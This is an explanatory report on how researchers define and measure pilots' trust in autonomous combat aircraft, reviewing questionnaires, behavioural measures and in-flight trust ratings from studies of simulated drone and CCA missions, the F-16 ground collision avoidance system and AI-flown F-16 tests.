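# Measuring pilots' trust in combat aircraft autonomy during flight

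## What is trust in an autonomous aircraft, and why measure it in flight?

Trust in automation is the attitude that an automated system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers have applied the idea to machines since at least the 1970s, including to explain why crews leave a failing autopilot in control and why some paper-mill workers rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust now matters to air forces because software flies fighter aircraft in tests and the United States has begun to buy uncrewed jets for fighter pilots to command. A pilot who trusts such software too much may step in too late, and one who trusts it too little gives up much of the help it offers. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire after the flight, but some now try to measure it during the mission from pilots'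 reports, actions, gaze and physical responses.

In July, DARPA (2026), the US military's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent, meaning software that chooses and flies the manoeuvres, is controlling an F-16 on test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A human pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and look after the aims of the test, and can use a switch to take control or hand it back. Suppose the pilot is sorting distant radar contacts and talking to another aircraft when the jet rolls hard and drops its nose. The pilot did not foresee this manoeuvre, which may be a good way to close on the target or a mistake, and has a few seconds to decide whether to leave the software flying.

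### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See's definition above, from *Trust in Automation* (2004), limits trust to situations where a person depends on something to reach a goal and cannot be sure of reaching it. Both conditions hold for the F-16 pilot, who depends on the agent to bring the jet into position and may die if it errs.

The most widely cited alternative to this definition comes from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Some writers instead equate trust with the act of taking a risk. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) counted more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature, and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

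Whether trust is defined as an attitude or as behaviour affects how it can be measured. Lee and See treat it as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the system. The attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A recording of the switch position shows only whether the pilot left the software in control. That depends on trust, but also on workload (the mental demand of the pilot's tasks at that moment), the pilot's confidence in their own flying, and whether there was time to act.

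Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation, and a disengagement is taking control back. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs in the situation at hand. It is a property of the aircraft, whatever the pilot thinks of it, but Razin and Alexander stress that it varies with the goal, the operating environment and the level of risk.

In the F-16, the agent's performance, the pilot's trust and the pilot's reliance can each change without the others. The agent may fly intercepts well in clear air but badly once cloud blocks its infrared sensor. If the pilot has no sign of the change, they trust the agent as much as before and keep leaving it in control. Trust can also fall while the agent performs exactly as before, for example after a colleague describes a bad flight, and the uneasy pilot may still not take over. Reliance can change for reasons unrelated to performance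 or trust. A pilot occupied with a missile warning may leave the agent in control by default, and a test rule may require a pilot who fully trusts the agent to take over at a set altitude.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See graphed the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical, so that calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, where a person trusts the system more than its capability warrants, and below it is undertrust, which they called distrust. The pilot in the cloud now overtrusts the aircraft, even though the pilot's level of trust hasn't changed. The pilot who heard the story at breakfast may now undertrust it, or may have overtrusted it before and be better calibrated now, and we can't tell which by observing only the pilot.

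Plotting real data on the graph is difficult because trust and capability are measured in different units. A researcher cannot subtract a success rate of 90 percent from a trust rating of four out of five to measure overtrust. Lee and See also describe two other ways trust can fit a system badly. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions. A pilot with high specificity might trust the agent to fly an intercept but not to fly near the ground, and a single overall rating would hide that difference.

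### Which parts of trust can change during a mission

In a 2015 review of experiments on trust in automation, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with personality, culture and age. Situational trust depends on external conditions (task difficulty, workload and risk) and on the person's state (mood, self-confidence and spare attention). Learned trust comes from experience and information about the system. Some of it forms before use, through training, reputation and earlier encounters, and some forms during use, as the person watches how the system performs.

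For many fighter pilots, a mission lasts a few hours at most, and dispositional trust will hardly change in that time. What the pilot learned before take-off is also fixed, though new events can overlay it. Situational trust can shift within seconds, when a routine transit turns into an engagement or a second task arrives. The part of learned trust that forms during use can shift just as quickly. If the agent's steep descent ends in a perfect firing position, the pilot will probably be calmer during the next one.

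Psychologists draw a similar distinction between trait trust, a person's general readiness to trust automation, and state trust, their trust in one system at one time. Trait trust corresponds roughly to Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer, while all three layers affect state trust. The distinction is less clear in practice. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) say that a bad experience with other automation, or a poor report from a colleague, can lower trait trust before a person has used the new system (*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory).

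A questionnaire on the ground can therefore capture the trust a pilot already has before the flight, but researchers have to measure the rest in flight. A single low reading is also ambiguous, because the pilot may be wary of all automation or may have just watched this system make a mistake. Telling these apart requires a baseline for each pilot.

### Three kinds of combat autonomy

Pilots meet autonomy in combat aircraft in quite different forms, and misplaced trust costs something different in each.

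Some autonomy stays in the background and acts rarely. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, for example, pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. The typical danger of undertrust is that this protection is missing when the pilot needs it. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a briefing on the US Air Force Research Laboratory's studies, notes that some F-16 units at first flew with the system off. Overtrust would mean flying with thinner safety margins because the pilot expects the system to step in. Because such a system seldom acts, pilots have few chances to learn about it from experience, and observers have few chances to see trust reflected in pilots' behaviour.

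An agent that flies the pilot's own aircraft, by contrast, acts all the time, and this kind is still in testing. The best-known example is the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind, heavily modified F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, which flew AI-controlled dogfights under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AI agents flew it through 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared search-and-track pod. The Air Force disclosed the tests in August. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38, a crewed jet trainer. The F-16s at Eglin extend the work to standard aircraft. Engineers added a kit that lets software control the flight and the sensors without changing the jet's core software, and DARPA plans to use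 the fleet to test several agents and, later, formations. Its outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said in the same announcement that many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform, and how trustworthy it will be, in the confusion of real war.

Overtrust in this setting can kill the pilot. Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose crew trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. According to the Army report, people who trust a system too much pay less attention to it, drop "out of the loop" and miss the errors they were there to catch. Undertrust increases the pilot's workload. A pilot who checks every turn the agent makes is in effect still flying the jet, and has less attention for the mission the agent was meant to free them for. This extra monitoring also causes mistakes of its own, according to the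 same report.

The third kind is the uncrewed aircraft under a pilot's command. The US Air Force calls its version collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which are designed to operate with crewed fighters. These are the furthest along of the new systems. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded its first production contracts for CCAs to General Atomics and Anduril, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*. General Atomics makes the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril makes the FQ-44A Fury; the prototypes are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. In September the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, said the service intended to have at least 500 autonomous aircraft in operation by 2032, according to Stassis (2026) in *Vengeance and Fury*.

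In the autumn, the tests came closer to how squadrons would use the aircraft. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*). The F-22 is to be the first fighter to direct CCAs in the air. By the end of November, both types had fired an air-to-air missile, the Fury nearly six months before the Vengeance (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The Vengeance fired at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Before that shot, the Air Force had flown the Vengeance with inert weapons, partly to confirm that it carried out operators' commands precisely. This checked the aircraft's trustworthiness under test conditions, but it didn't show how a fighter pilot directing several such aircraft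 will come to trust them.

A pilot commanding a CCA is not on board, so they cannot feel it roll and rely mostly on a display and a data link. The people at risk from an error may be the crews of other aircraft. Overtrust has already proved dangerous with the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air defence missile system that operators supervise in this way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Razin and Alexander write that in both cases the operators had the time and means to examine the radar track, conclude that it was not a missile and stop the engagement. They did not, because their training had taught them to trust the system when it reported something odd.

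Razin and Alexander add that many factors contributed, and that removing any one of them would have prevented the deaths. One background condition, the limited testing before the war, bears directly on calibration. The Army had tested the Patriot with a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust probably lacked specificity, because they extended the trust that the system had earned against missiles to the separate job of telling missiles from friendly aircraft.

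Undertrust in a CCA would be less dramatic and harder to see afterwards. The pilot might keep the aircraft close, give it only trivial tasks, or confirm each of its steps by hand. Any of these takes up attention that the aircraft was supposed to save, and the demand grows quickly when the pilot supervises several aircraft.

### Why measure during the flight, and with what

A debriefing can reveal that a pilot trusted the agent too much at a certain point. That finding may improve training or the next version of the software, but it comes too late to affect the pilot's decision in flight. The pilot's trust and the system's trustworthiness can both change within seconds, so a mismatch may appear and disappear within a single manoeuvre. Razin and Alexander conclude that testers need to assess trust more than once.

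Another reason to measure trust in flight is that engineers would like the aircraft itself to use the measurement, for instance to warn a pilot who has stopped checking a degraded sensor. According to the Army report, measures meant to inform automation must be continuous, valid and reliable, and their values must be on an interval or ratio scale. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, so a fall from five to four is as large as one from three to two. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Few people would claim that an answer such as "I somewhat trust this system" is on either scale.

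Measures of trust fall into three categories, which are also used in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by researchers at George Mason University and the US Air Force Academy. In self-report measures, people state their own trust. Behavioural measures are based on actions, such as disengaging the automation, and physiological measures on bodily signals, such as heart rate or brain activity. A trust indicator is any observation from which someone infers trust, including these actions and signals.

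Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, assessed which of these measures would suit military flying. They searched ten years of literature in Google Scholar, the EBSCO databases and the US Defense Technical Information Center. Aeromedical research scientists then rated the quality of the studies behind each measure, and qualified military pilots rated how appropriate the measure would be in the operational setting. The researchers highly recommended 28 of the 57 measures. They recommended another 23 with caution because of specific limitations that users would need to consider, and did not recommend the remaining 6 because they found too little evidence of reliable use.

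Ranes and her co-authors recommend 28 measures, but the two ratings behind that total cover less than it suggests. Pilots can judge well whether a sensor would get in the way or a question would distract. Their judgments and good studies done elsewhere don't establish whether the resulting number tracks trust in a manoeuvring aircraft. The team undertook the review because researchers had given little thought to how the measures perform in operational environments, and they end it by calling for tests there. The recommended measures are therefore best treated as candidates worth trying in flight.

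The Army report, which shares its first author with the review, compares the families of measures in more detail. Behavioural measures scored highest on both research quality and suitability. The highly recommended ones record how often operators act on the automation's recommendations, hand it a task they could do by hand, override it or leave it alone, and how long they take to respond to its alerts. The two best-rated self-reports were questionnaires, one on a person's general propensity to trust technology and one on trust in a particular system. The review considered self-reports of trait trust feasible before a flight or immediately after it, so they don't cover the flight itself. Several physiological measures also passed, but the Army team left them out of its own experiment, reasoning that all of them register arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

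## What do questionnaires given after a mission miss?

Four trust questionnaires recur in the military literature. They differ a good deal in what counts towards a trust score.

### How the main questionnaires work

Researchers measure trait trust with short propensity scales. The Adapted Propensity to Trust in Technology Questionnaire has six statements about automation in general, and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. A similar six-item scale includes the statement that the respondent's tendency to trust machines is high. Because the statements are not about a particular aircraft, a pilot can fill in the form well before a flight.

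The most widely used instrument for measuring state trust in a particular system is a 12-item checklist, published in a journal in 2000. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) based it on how people understand words about trust, because earlier questionnaires were based on their designers' theories. With seven graduate students of linguistics and English, they collected 96 words related to trust or distrust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to either idea, and another group compared a shorter list of 30 words in pairs. The researchers then sorted the words into 12 groups of similar meaning and wrote a statement for each group.

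Five of the statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that its actions will cause harm. The other seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get one score, researchers reverse the ratings of the five distrust statements and average all 12, though some score trust and distrust separately.

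Some of the 12 statements fit a combat aircraft poorly. One of the five negative statements is that the system is underhanded, but few pilots would think of an autopilot that way. The last statement is that the respondent is familiar with the system. Agreeing with it raises the trust score, even for a pilot who knows an agent well enough to distrust it.

On Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, published in 2016, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for instance, function successfully, malfunction or tell friend from foe. Researchers combine the 40 answers into a single percentage. Individual answers put trust in the same units as capability, so a tester could compare how often a pilot expects the agent to succeed with how often it does. The total can't be compared with performance in this way because it also includes how friendly and lifelike the robot is, which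 no flight test measures.

*Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), a review in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, reports that Schaefer's paper met 4 of 13 criteria for sound construction. Schaefer's paper does not define trust, and it identifies only 11 items of a short form that is supposed to have 14. The criteria concern what a paper reports, so a low score may reflect missing detail as much as a bad scale. The database's reviewers made a similar criticism of the 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues, who had tested words. The finished checklist consists of statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested those before publication.

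The newest of the four is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST. Wojton, Porter and colleagues, most of them then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, published it in 2020 after trying it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding, such as whether the respondent knows the system's limitations. The other five concern performance, such as whether the system behaves consistently and rarely surprises them. The two parts are best scored separately, because a pilot who knows exactly how an agent fails in cloud could score high on understanding and low on performance, and end up with the same combined score as a colleague who gave every statement a middling rating.

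### One score for a changing flight

Suppose a pilot could rate their trust from 1 to 5 at every moment of a 15-minute engagement. For 13 minutes the rating is 4.5. Then the agent loses its target in cloud and turns the wrong way, and for two minutes the rating is 1.5. The average over the engagement is

(13 × 4.5 + 2 × 1.5) / 15 = 4.1.

An engineer who sees only the average of 4.1 will conclude that the pilot trusted the agent. That is true of most of the engagement, but not of the two minutes when the pilot was most likely to take over. Another pilot whose trust stayed at 4.1 throughout would get the same score. If the agent was failing in the cloud, the first pilot was right to trust it less, while the second trusted it too much.

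In experiments too, a single trust score can cover periods when the software performed well and periods when it performed badly. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people direct simulated drones in 12-minute search-and-rescue missions. Every three minutes, the software switched between good and poor route recommendations. Participants completed Schaefer's scale after each mission, so each score covered six minutes of good recommendations and six minutes of poor ones. The researchers knew this and also collected ratings during the missions.

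After landing, pilots reconstruct the flight from memory rather than work out an average. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end. Two frightening minutes could therefore count for far more than 13 percent of the total, or far less if the rest of the flight went smoothly.

Pilots who fill in a questionnaire after a mission already know how it turned out, and this can change how they remember their trust in the agent. For example, when the jet rolls hard and drops its nose, a pilot may be unable to tell whether the agent is making a mistake. An hour later, the pilot knows that the manoeuvre led to a good firing position and may honestly report having trusted the agent throughout. If the same manoeuvre had spoiled the attack, the pilot might remember having doubts from the start. The error can go in either direction, so researchers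 cannot remove it with a fixed correction.

Researchers could give the questionnaire more often, but *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), a validation study of the 12-item checklist, describes how filling in 12 items interrupts people's work with a system and may change how they work with it. Researchers therefore usually wait until the end of a task. The same study produced a three-item version for repeated use. A shorter form is less disruptive, but if a pilot fills it in after landing, memory and knowledge of the outcome affect the answers just as they would with 12 items.

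### From belief to action

Even a perfect record of a pilot's trust would not show what the pilot did. Hartzler and colleagues argue that most questionnaires, including the checklist, mainly measure beliefs about how trustworthy a system is, while actions also depend on other things, such as how risky the situation seems. They therefore expect scores and actions to correlate poorly.

Trust in a system appears strongly linked to the intention to use it, which is the step before action. The 2025 validation study included two online studies of 270 people each, in which participants read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car. People who read about a system that performed well gave it higher checklist scores than people who read about one that performed badly. A statistical model that included these trust scores accounted for more than 70 percent of the variation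 in how willing people said they were to use the system, and the trust score was its only significant predictor. However, participants never used the systems. They reported their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other, about the same imaginary case, which makes the two more likely to agree.

In 1998, Jian and colleagues suggested a harder test, in which researchers would let the quality of an automated system decline and see whether people both use it less and rate it lower. Ranes and colleagues ran a similar experiment, which they reported in November 2025.

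The participants were 17 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each used a joystick and a mouse to do four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Software could take over any of the tasks. The aviators could turn it on or off at any time, and an on-screen prompt suggested turning it on if their performance on a task fell below a threshold. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70 percent reliable and two with automation that was 90 percent reliable. They filled in the six-item propensity questionnaire before the first trial and the 12-item checklist after every trial, while the computer logged when the automation was on and who had started it.

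Aviators who reported more trait trust on one questionnaire also reported more state trust on the other (p = .047). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers conventionally call anything below .05 significant. Neither questionnaire predicted what the aviators did. For reliance, measured as the share of time the automation was on, all the p-values were above .48. Trait and state trust did not predict whether an aviator would hand over a job unprompted (p = .738 and .990) or switch the automation on when prompted (p = .716 and .386). The aviators also did not use the automation significantly less when it was 70 percent reliable than when it was 90 percent reliable.

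The type of task made much more difference. Across the 68 trials, aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high. They tended to leave the automation on longer when they had started it themselves than when they had followed a prompt. Task scores rose by about one point for every 10 percent more time the automation was on. It did not lower the aviators' workload ratings, perhaps because they kept watching what it did.

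Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, and they recommend relying less on questionnaires and more on records of what operators do. The recommendation is sensible, but 17 people are too few to establish that the gap is general. Each aviator has only one score for trait trust, and with 17 scores a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a respectable figure for this kind of questionnaire, an experiment this size would detect it only about one time in five. The checklist gave four scores per aviator, which helps somewhat, although scores from the same person are not independent. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate link, but a very strong one is unlikely, since the effects of job type and workload were plain in the same small group.

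The desktop task limits the finding in another way, because these aviators risked only a poor score. With so little at risk, an aviator may switch on automation they don't trust just to see whether it helps. The link between trust and reliance could be stronger in an aircraft at low altitude, or weaker if the pilot is too busy to choose. The difference between 70 and 90 percent was also modest, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators found both good enough.

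The paper does not report whether checklist scores differed between the two reliability levels, which leaves two possible explanations for why the aviators used the worse automation as much as the better. They may have noticed that it was worse and trusted it less, but used it anyway because they needed the help, which would be a gap between belief and behaviour. Or they may not have noticed the difference in five-minute trials, in which case they had no reason to trust it less and their behaviour was consistent with their beliefs.

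In an earlier and much larger experiment with TOAST, described in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) paid 294 people online to sort images of bullets from images of empty casings. Software called Helper, which was accurate either 60 or 90 percent of the time, could do the sorting for them. In the final round, participants decided before each group of four images whether to use Helper or sort by hand, knowing how many points a mistake would cost. When a mistake cost one point, 56 percent chose to sort by hand, and when it cost 100 points, 66 percent did. How strongly each person's choices shifted with the penalty had practically no correlation with their final TOAST score (−0.03).

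With a sample of 294, Porter and Fealing probably didn't miss a moderate correlation, but the shift in choices is an odd substitute for reliance. A participant who always used Helper and one who never did would both show no shift, though their trust may have been at opposite extremes. The TOAST questionnaire did pick up poor performance after the first round of sorting, when scores had fallen among people with the 60 percent version of Helper and held steady among those with the 90 percent version. After the final round, scores fell in both groups. A questionnaire can evidently detect users' disappointment with a system even where it does not predict their next decision.

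### Slow changes and rare events

For some combat autonomy, there is hardly any pilot behaviour to record, and the best evidence of trust comes from asking pilots. The clearest example is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which is meant for pilots who have become disoriented or lost consciousness under high g-forces. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot can't act on. When this system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five g and returns control to the pilot. Its developers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past.

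The developers' first design principle was to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, the second was not to get in the pilot's way, and the third was to avoid a collision. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment they were comfortable with. The pilots then rated how anxious they had been, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers used these flights to work out what they call a nuisance budget, the time between the moment when an automatic pull-up stops seeming premature to a pilot and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. Self-report worked well here because each rating referred to a single action the pilot had just taken.

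Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied how pilots come to trust the finished system. They surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes about what had raised or lowered their trust over time. The pilots mainly worried that the system would interfere when they didn't need it, and they became much more accepting once testing had settled that concern. They also trusted it more because they had seen it work and because it flew the same recovery they had learned in training. Two chevrons on the head-up display, which move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point of a pull-up, let them anticipate when the system would act.

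Such changes build up over many flights, so a rating taken during a single flight would add little. But the interviews share a weakness with all retrospective accounts, because the pilots described their early doubts after they had come to accept the system. Lyons and colleagues had no ratings from each stage to compare with the pilots' memories. Test pilots had also seen the system operate under controlled conditions, which many squadron pilots will not have done.

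An observer has no obvious alternative to measure. A squadron pilot may fly for years without triggering a pull-up. A pull-up lasts seconds, and the pilot may be unconscious, in which case leaving the system in control is no sign of trust. The on-off switch gives perhaps one observation per flight, and pilots may set it according to their unit's rules. Overtrust might appear as bolder flying near the ground. Lyons and colleagues raise the possibility that pilots could use the chevrons to judge how close they can safely go, which would defeat the purpose of a system meant for emergencies. An analyst might find such a change in altitude records from hundreds of flights, but would still have to rule out new tactics, different terrain and a change of mission as causes.

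Repeated questionnaires are also useful when people learn to use new equipment over days or weeks. In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with a focus on how people work with them. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the centre's work at an Army laboratory in New Jersey. They collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing. The systems included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying weapons. None of the events involved pilots supervising an aircraft from the cockpit.

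At one three-week exercise, members of a platoon completed trust questionnaires before training on a drone, after training, after platoon missions and after company missions. That schedule can show whether trust rises with practice or falls after a bad day. At the live firing, equipment failures could have caused such a fall. The drone trials ended when all three drones had broken, and because of a malfunction, only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice with the armed robot.

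The team also wrote a new questionnaire, because the existing ones were too general for weapons in battle. Soldiers compared the AI with a human "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire, staying concealed and not firing on their own side. The researchers then ran a factor analysis on responses from three of the events to find groups of questions that people tend to answer in related ways. Three of the four groups more or less made sense as parts of trust: whether the device works and follows the mission plan, how dangerous or negligent it is, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust whose answers ran opposite to the expected direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not clearly measure trust, and they suspect that confusing questions, some of which combined two questions in one, were part of the reason.

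The researchers planned to revise the questionnaire and were still analysing video and audio from body cameras and microphones. Measures for combat pilots are not much more developed. The Department of Defense's guidance for testing autonomous systems during development, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), describes its models and measures of how people and these systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature" and lists this among the open challenges.

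## Can pilots report their trust while they work?

A pilot in the middle of an engagement can't fill in a 12-item checklist but may have time to give a single number. The idea goes back at least to 1992, when John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could set each of two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control, and they rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each of 60 trials over three days. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after the two trials in which one failed.

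A rating after each trial shows how trust changes from one trial to the next, but not how it changes within a trial. To capture this, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, had people report their trust while working with a robot whose reliability dropped. When the drop came early, people lost trust in the robot, but the usual measures after the run hid that loss. Trust also showed inertia, meaning it tended to persist when the robot's reliability changed.

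A single question about trust can pick up differences in software performance about as well as a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify images they had seen before, with advice from software that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Participants rated their trust on a 100-point scale after each of 40 trials and filled in two longer questionnaires at the end. The last single rating averaged 57 for the worst software and 82 for the best, while scores on one of the questionnaires, a 12-item checklist, averaged 51 and 65. The single ratings also varied more from person to person, which partly offsets the advantage of their wider gap.

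### How CONS works

Hartzler and colleagues drew on this work when they designed the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), a trust rating from 1 to 5 that operators update during a task. "Online" means that the rating is available throughout the task. In their version, 1 meant no trust in the software's recommendations and 5 meant total trust. An operator pressed T to raise the rating one point, B to lower it one point, or G to leave it unchanged. The current rating stayed visible in the bottom left corner of the screen.

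Operators could update the rating whenever they felt their trust had changed. A prompt also flashed 30 seconds after the start of a mission and 30 seconds after each report. If an operator didn't respond within 60 seconds, a researcher reminded them aloud.

The researchers carry each rating forward until the next report. If an operator lowers the rating from 4 to 3 and next reports 40 seconds later, the record shows a 3 for the whole interval. Any decision or glance during that time therefore has a trust rating. This rating can serve as a trust label, the value that a model learns to predict or that researchers check another indicator against. A later team used the ratings from this experiment to train a model that infers trust from gaze.

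The G key is useful because it distinguishes operators who considered the question and kept their rating from operators who didn't answer. The other two keys are less convenient when trust falls sharply, since going from 5 to 1 takes four presses. Operators also see their old rating while choosing a new one, which may bias the new rating towards the old.

### Ratings during a simulated drone rescue

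Hartzler and colleagues tried CONS in the search-and-rescue experiment in which the software switched between good and poor route recommendations every three minutes. They recruited 31 people and excluded three for not following the guidelines. Of the remaining 28, 13 had aviation experience and five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Participants directed either four or eight drones over Houston after an imaginary tornado to find survivors and deliver water, food and medical supplies. A good recommendation showed a drone carrying the needed supplies a clear route to survivors. A poor one might send the drone outside the search area or through smoke. The researchers did not tell participants that the quality would vary, and only 15 of the 28 noticed.

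The software offered two to four recommendations at a time. Participants could read them before deciding (verification), accept without reading (compliance) or dismiss them all without reading (rejection). They read 81.1 percent of the 841 sets before deciding, rejected 96 unread and accepted 23 unread. They ignored most of the rest.

Operators complied more often when their latest trust rating was high. Hartzler and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of each response at each trust level with the number expected if trust and response were unrelated. The relationship was highly significant (p < .001) but modest in size. However, there were only 23 acceptances across five trust levels, an average of fewer than five per level, which is few for this kind of test. The test also treats every response as independent, although each person contributed about 30, so a few trusting people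 who habitually accepted without reading could have produced much of the pattern.

The ratings changed only slightly with the quality of the advice. In the first three minutes of a mission, they averaged 2.98 when the recommendations were good and 2.66 when they were poor. The paper reports this comparison only for those three minutes, so it doesn't show whether ratings rose and fell with each later switch between good and poor advice, which would have been the best test of a continuous measure.

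Operators also ignored the on-screen prompts too often, and many reported their trust only after a researcher reminded them. A researcher can remind someone at a desk, but in a single-seat fighter the reminder would have to come over the radio or from the aircraft. Hartzler and colleagues planned to make the prompts more noticeable, and suggested a simpler choice between trust and no trust for use in the field. That would be quicker to answer, but it would miss a pilot's change from complete confidence to mild doubt.

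### Pilots commanding four aircraft from an F-16 simulator

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used CONS in a setting much closer to air combat. Their participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and commanded four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit. They rated their trust on the same tablet as often as they liked, and the rating scale blinked after 45 seconds without a rating.

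The task was to suppress enemy air defences. Each mission lasted up to 15 minutes and had five radar tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. The CCAs combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each track, and participants had orders to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could open the data from individual aircraft to check the score. After attacking a track or dismissing it as a decoy, they received a report on whether they had been right.

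Each participant flew four missions in varying order. The recommendations were right throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third mission, the first three recommendations were wrong and the last two were right. In the remaining mission, the recommendations were good at first and then got worse. Mean trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began with good recommendations and 2.37 in the other two.

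That gap of nearly one and a half points is far larger than the one in the drone experiment. The reports probably explain much of the difference, because participants could see from them when the advice had been wrong, while almost half of the drone operators never noticed that the quality of their advice varied. A combat pilot may have to wait much longer for such a report, or may never get one.

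The averages pool pilots and novices, so they do not show how the 14 pilots alone responded. The two groups may have responded differently, since the pilots were 17 years older on average and scored higher for trait trust (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5).

Scielzo and Lin calculated both averages with a time-weighted version of CONS, in which a rating counts for more the sooner it follows a report about a track. They don't give the formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose a participant enters a 2 five seconds after learning that they have attacked a decoy, and a 4 forty seconds after learning it. The plain average is 3. If the weight of each rating is one divided by the delay, the average becomes

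(2/5 + 4/40) / (1/5 + 1/40) = 2.2.

The time-weighted score therefore reflects people's immediate reactions to being right or wrong more than their trust during the rest of the mission. In *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) instead averaged the area under the curve of trust over time, so that a rating counts for more the longer it stands. They found that this captured a person's trust over the whole interaction better than a rating after the experiment. Their measure is the more natural summary for an engineer who wants to know how much a pilot trusted the aircraft overall. The time-weighted score is better suited to studying how a particular report affected trust.

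### Do first impressions last?

Scielzo and Lin conclude that the accuracy of the first recommendations anchored trust for the rest of the mission. Trust was not significantly higher when bad advice improved than when it stayed bad, nor significantly lower when good advice got worse than when it stayed good.

Averages over a whole mission could look like this with little or no anchoring. The outcome of the first recommendation can affect ratings throughout the mission, but participants learn the outcome of the last one when the mission is almost over. Also, most of the advice in the mission that improved was wrong. The paper is inconsistent about the mission that got worse. The text describes three good recommendations and then two bad ones, but the design table lists two good and then three bad. If the table is right, participants kept trusting a system that was wrong most of the time, which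 would be stronger evidence of anchoring.

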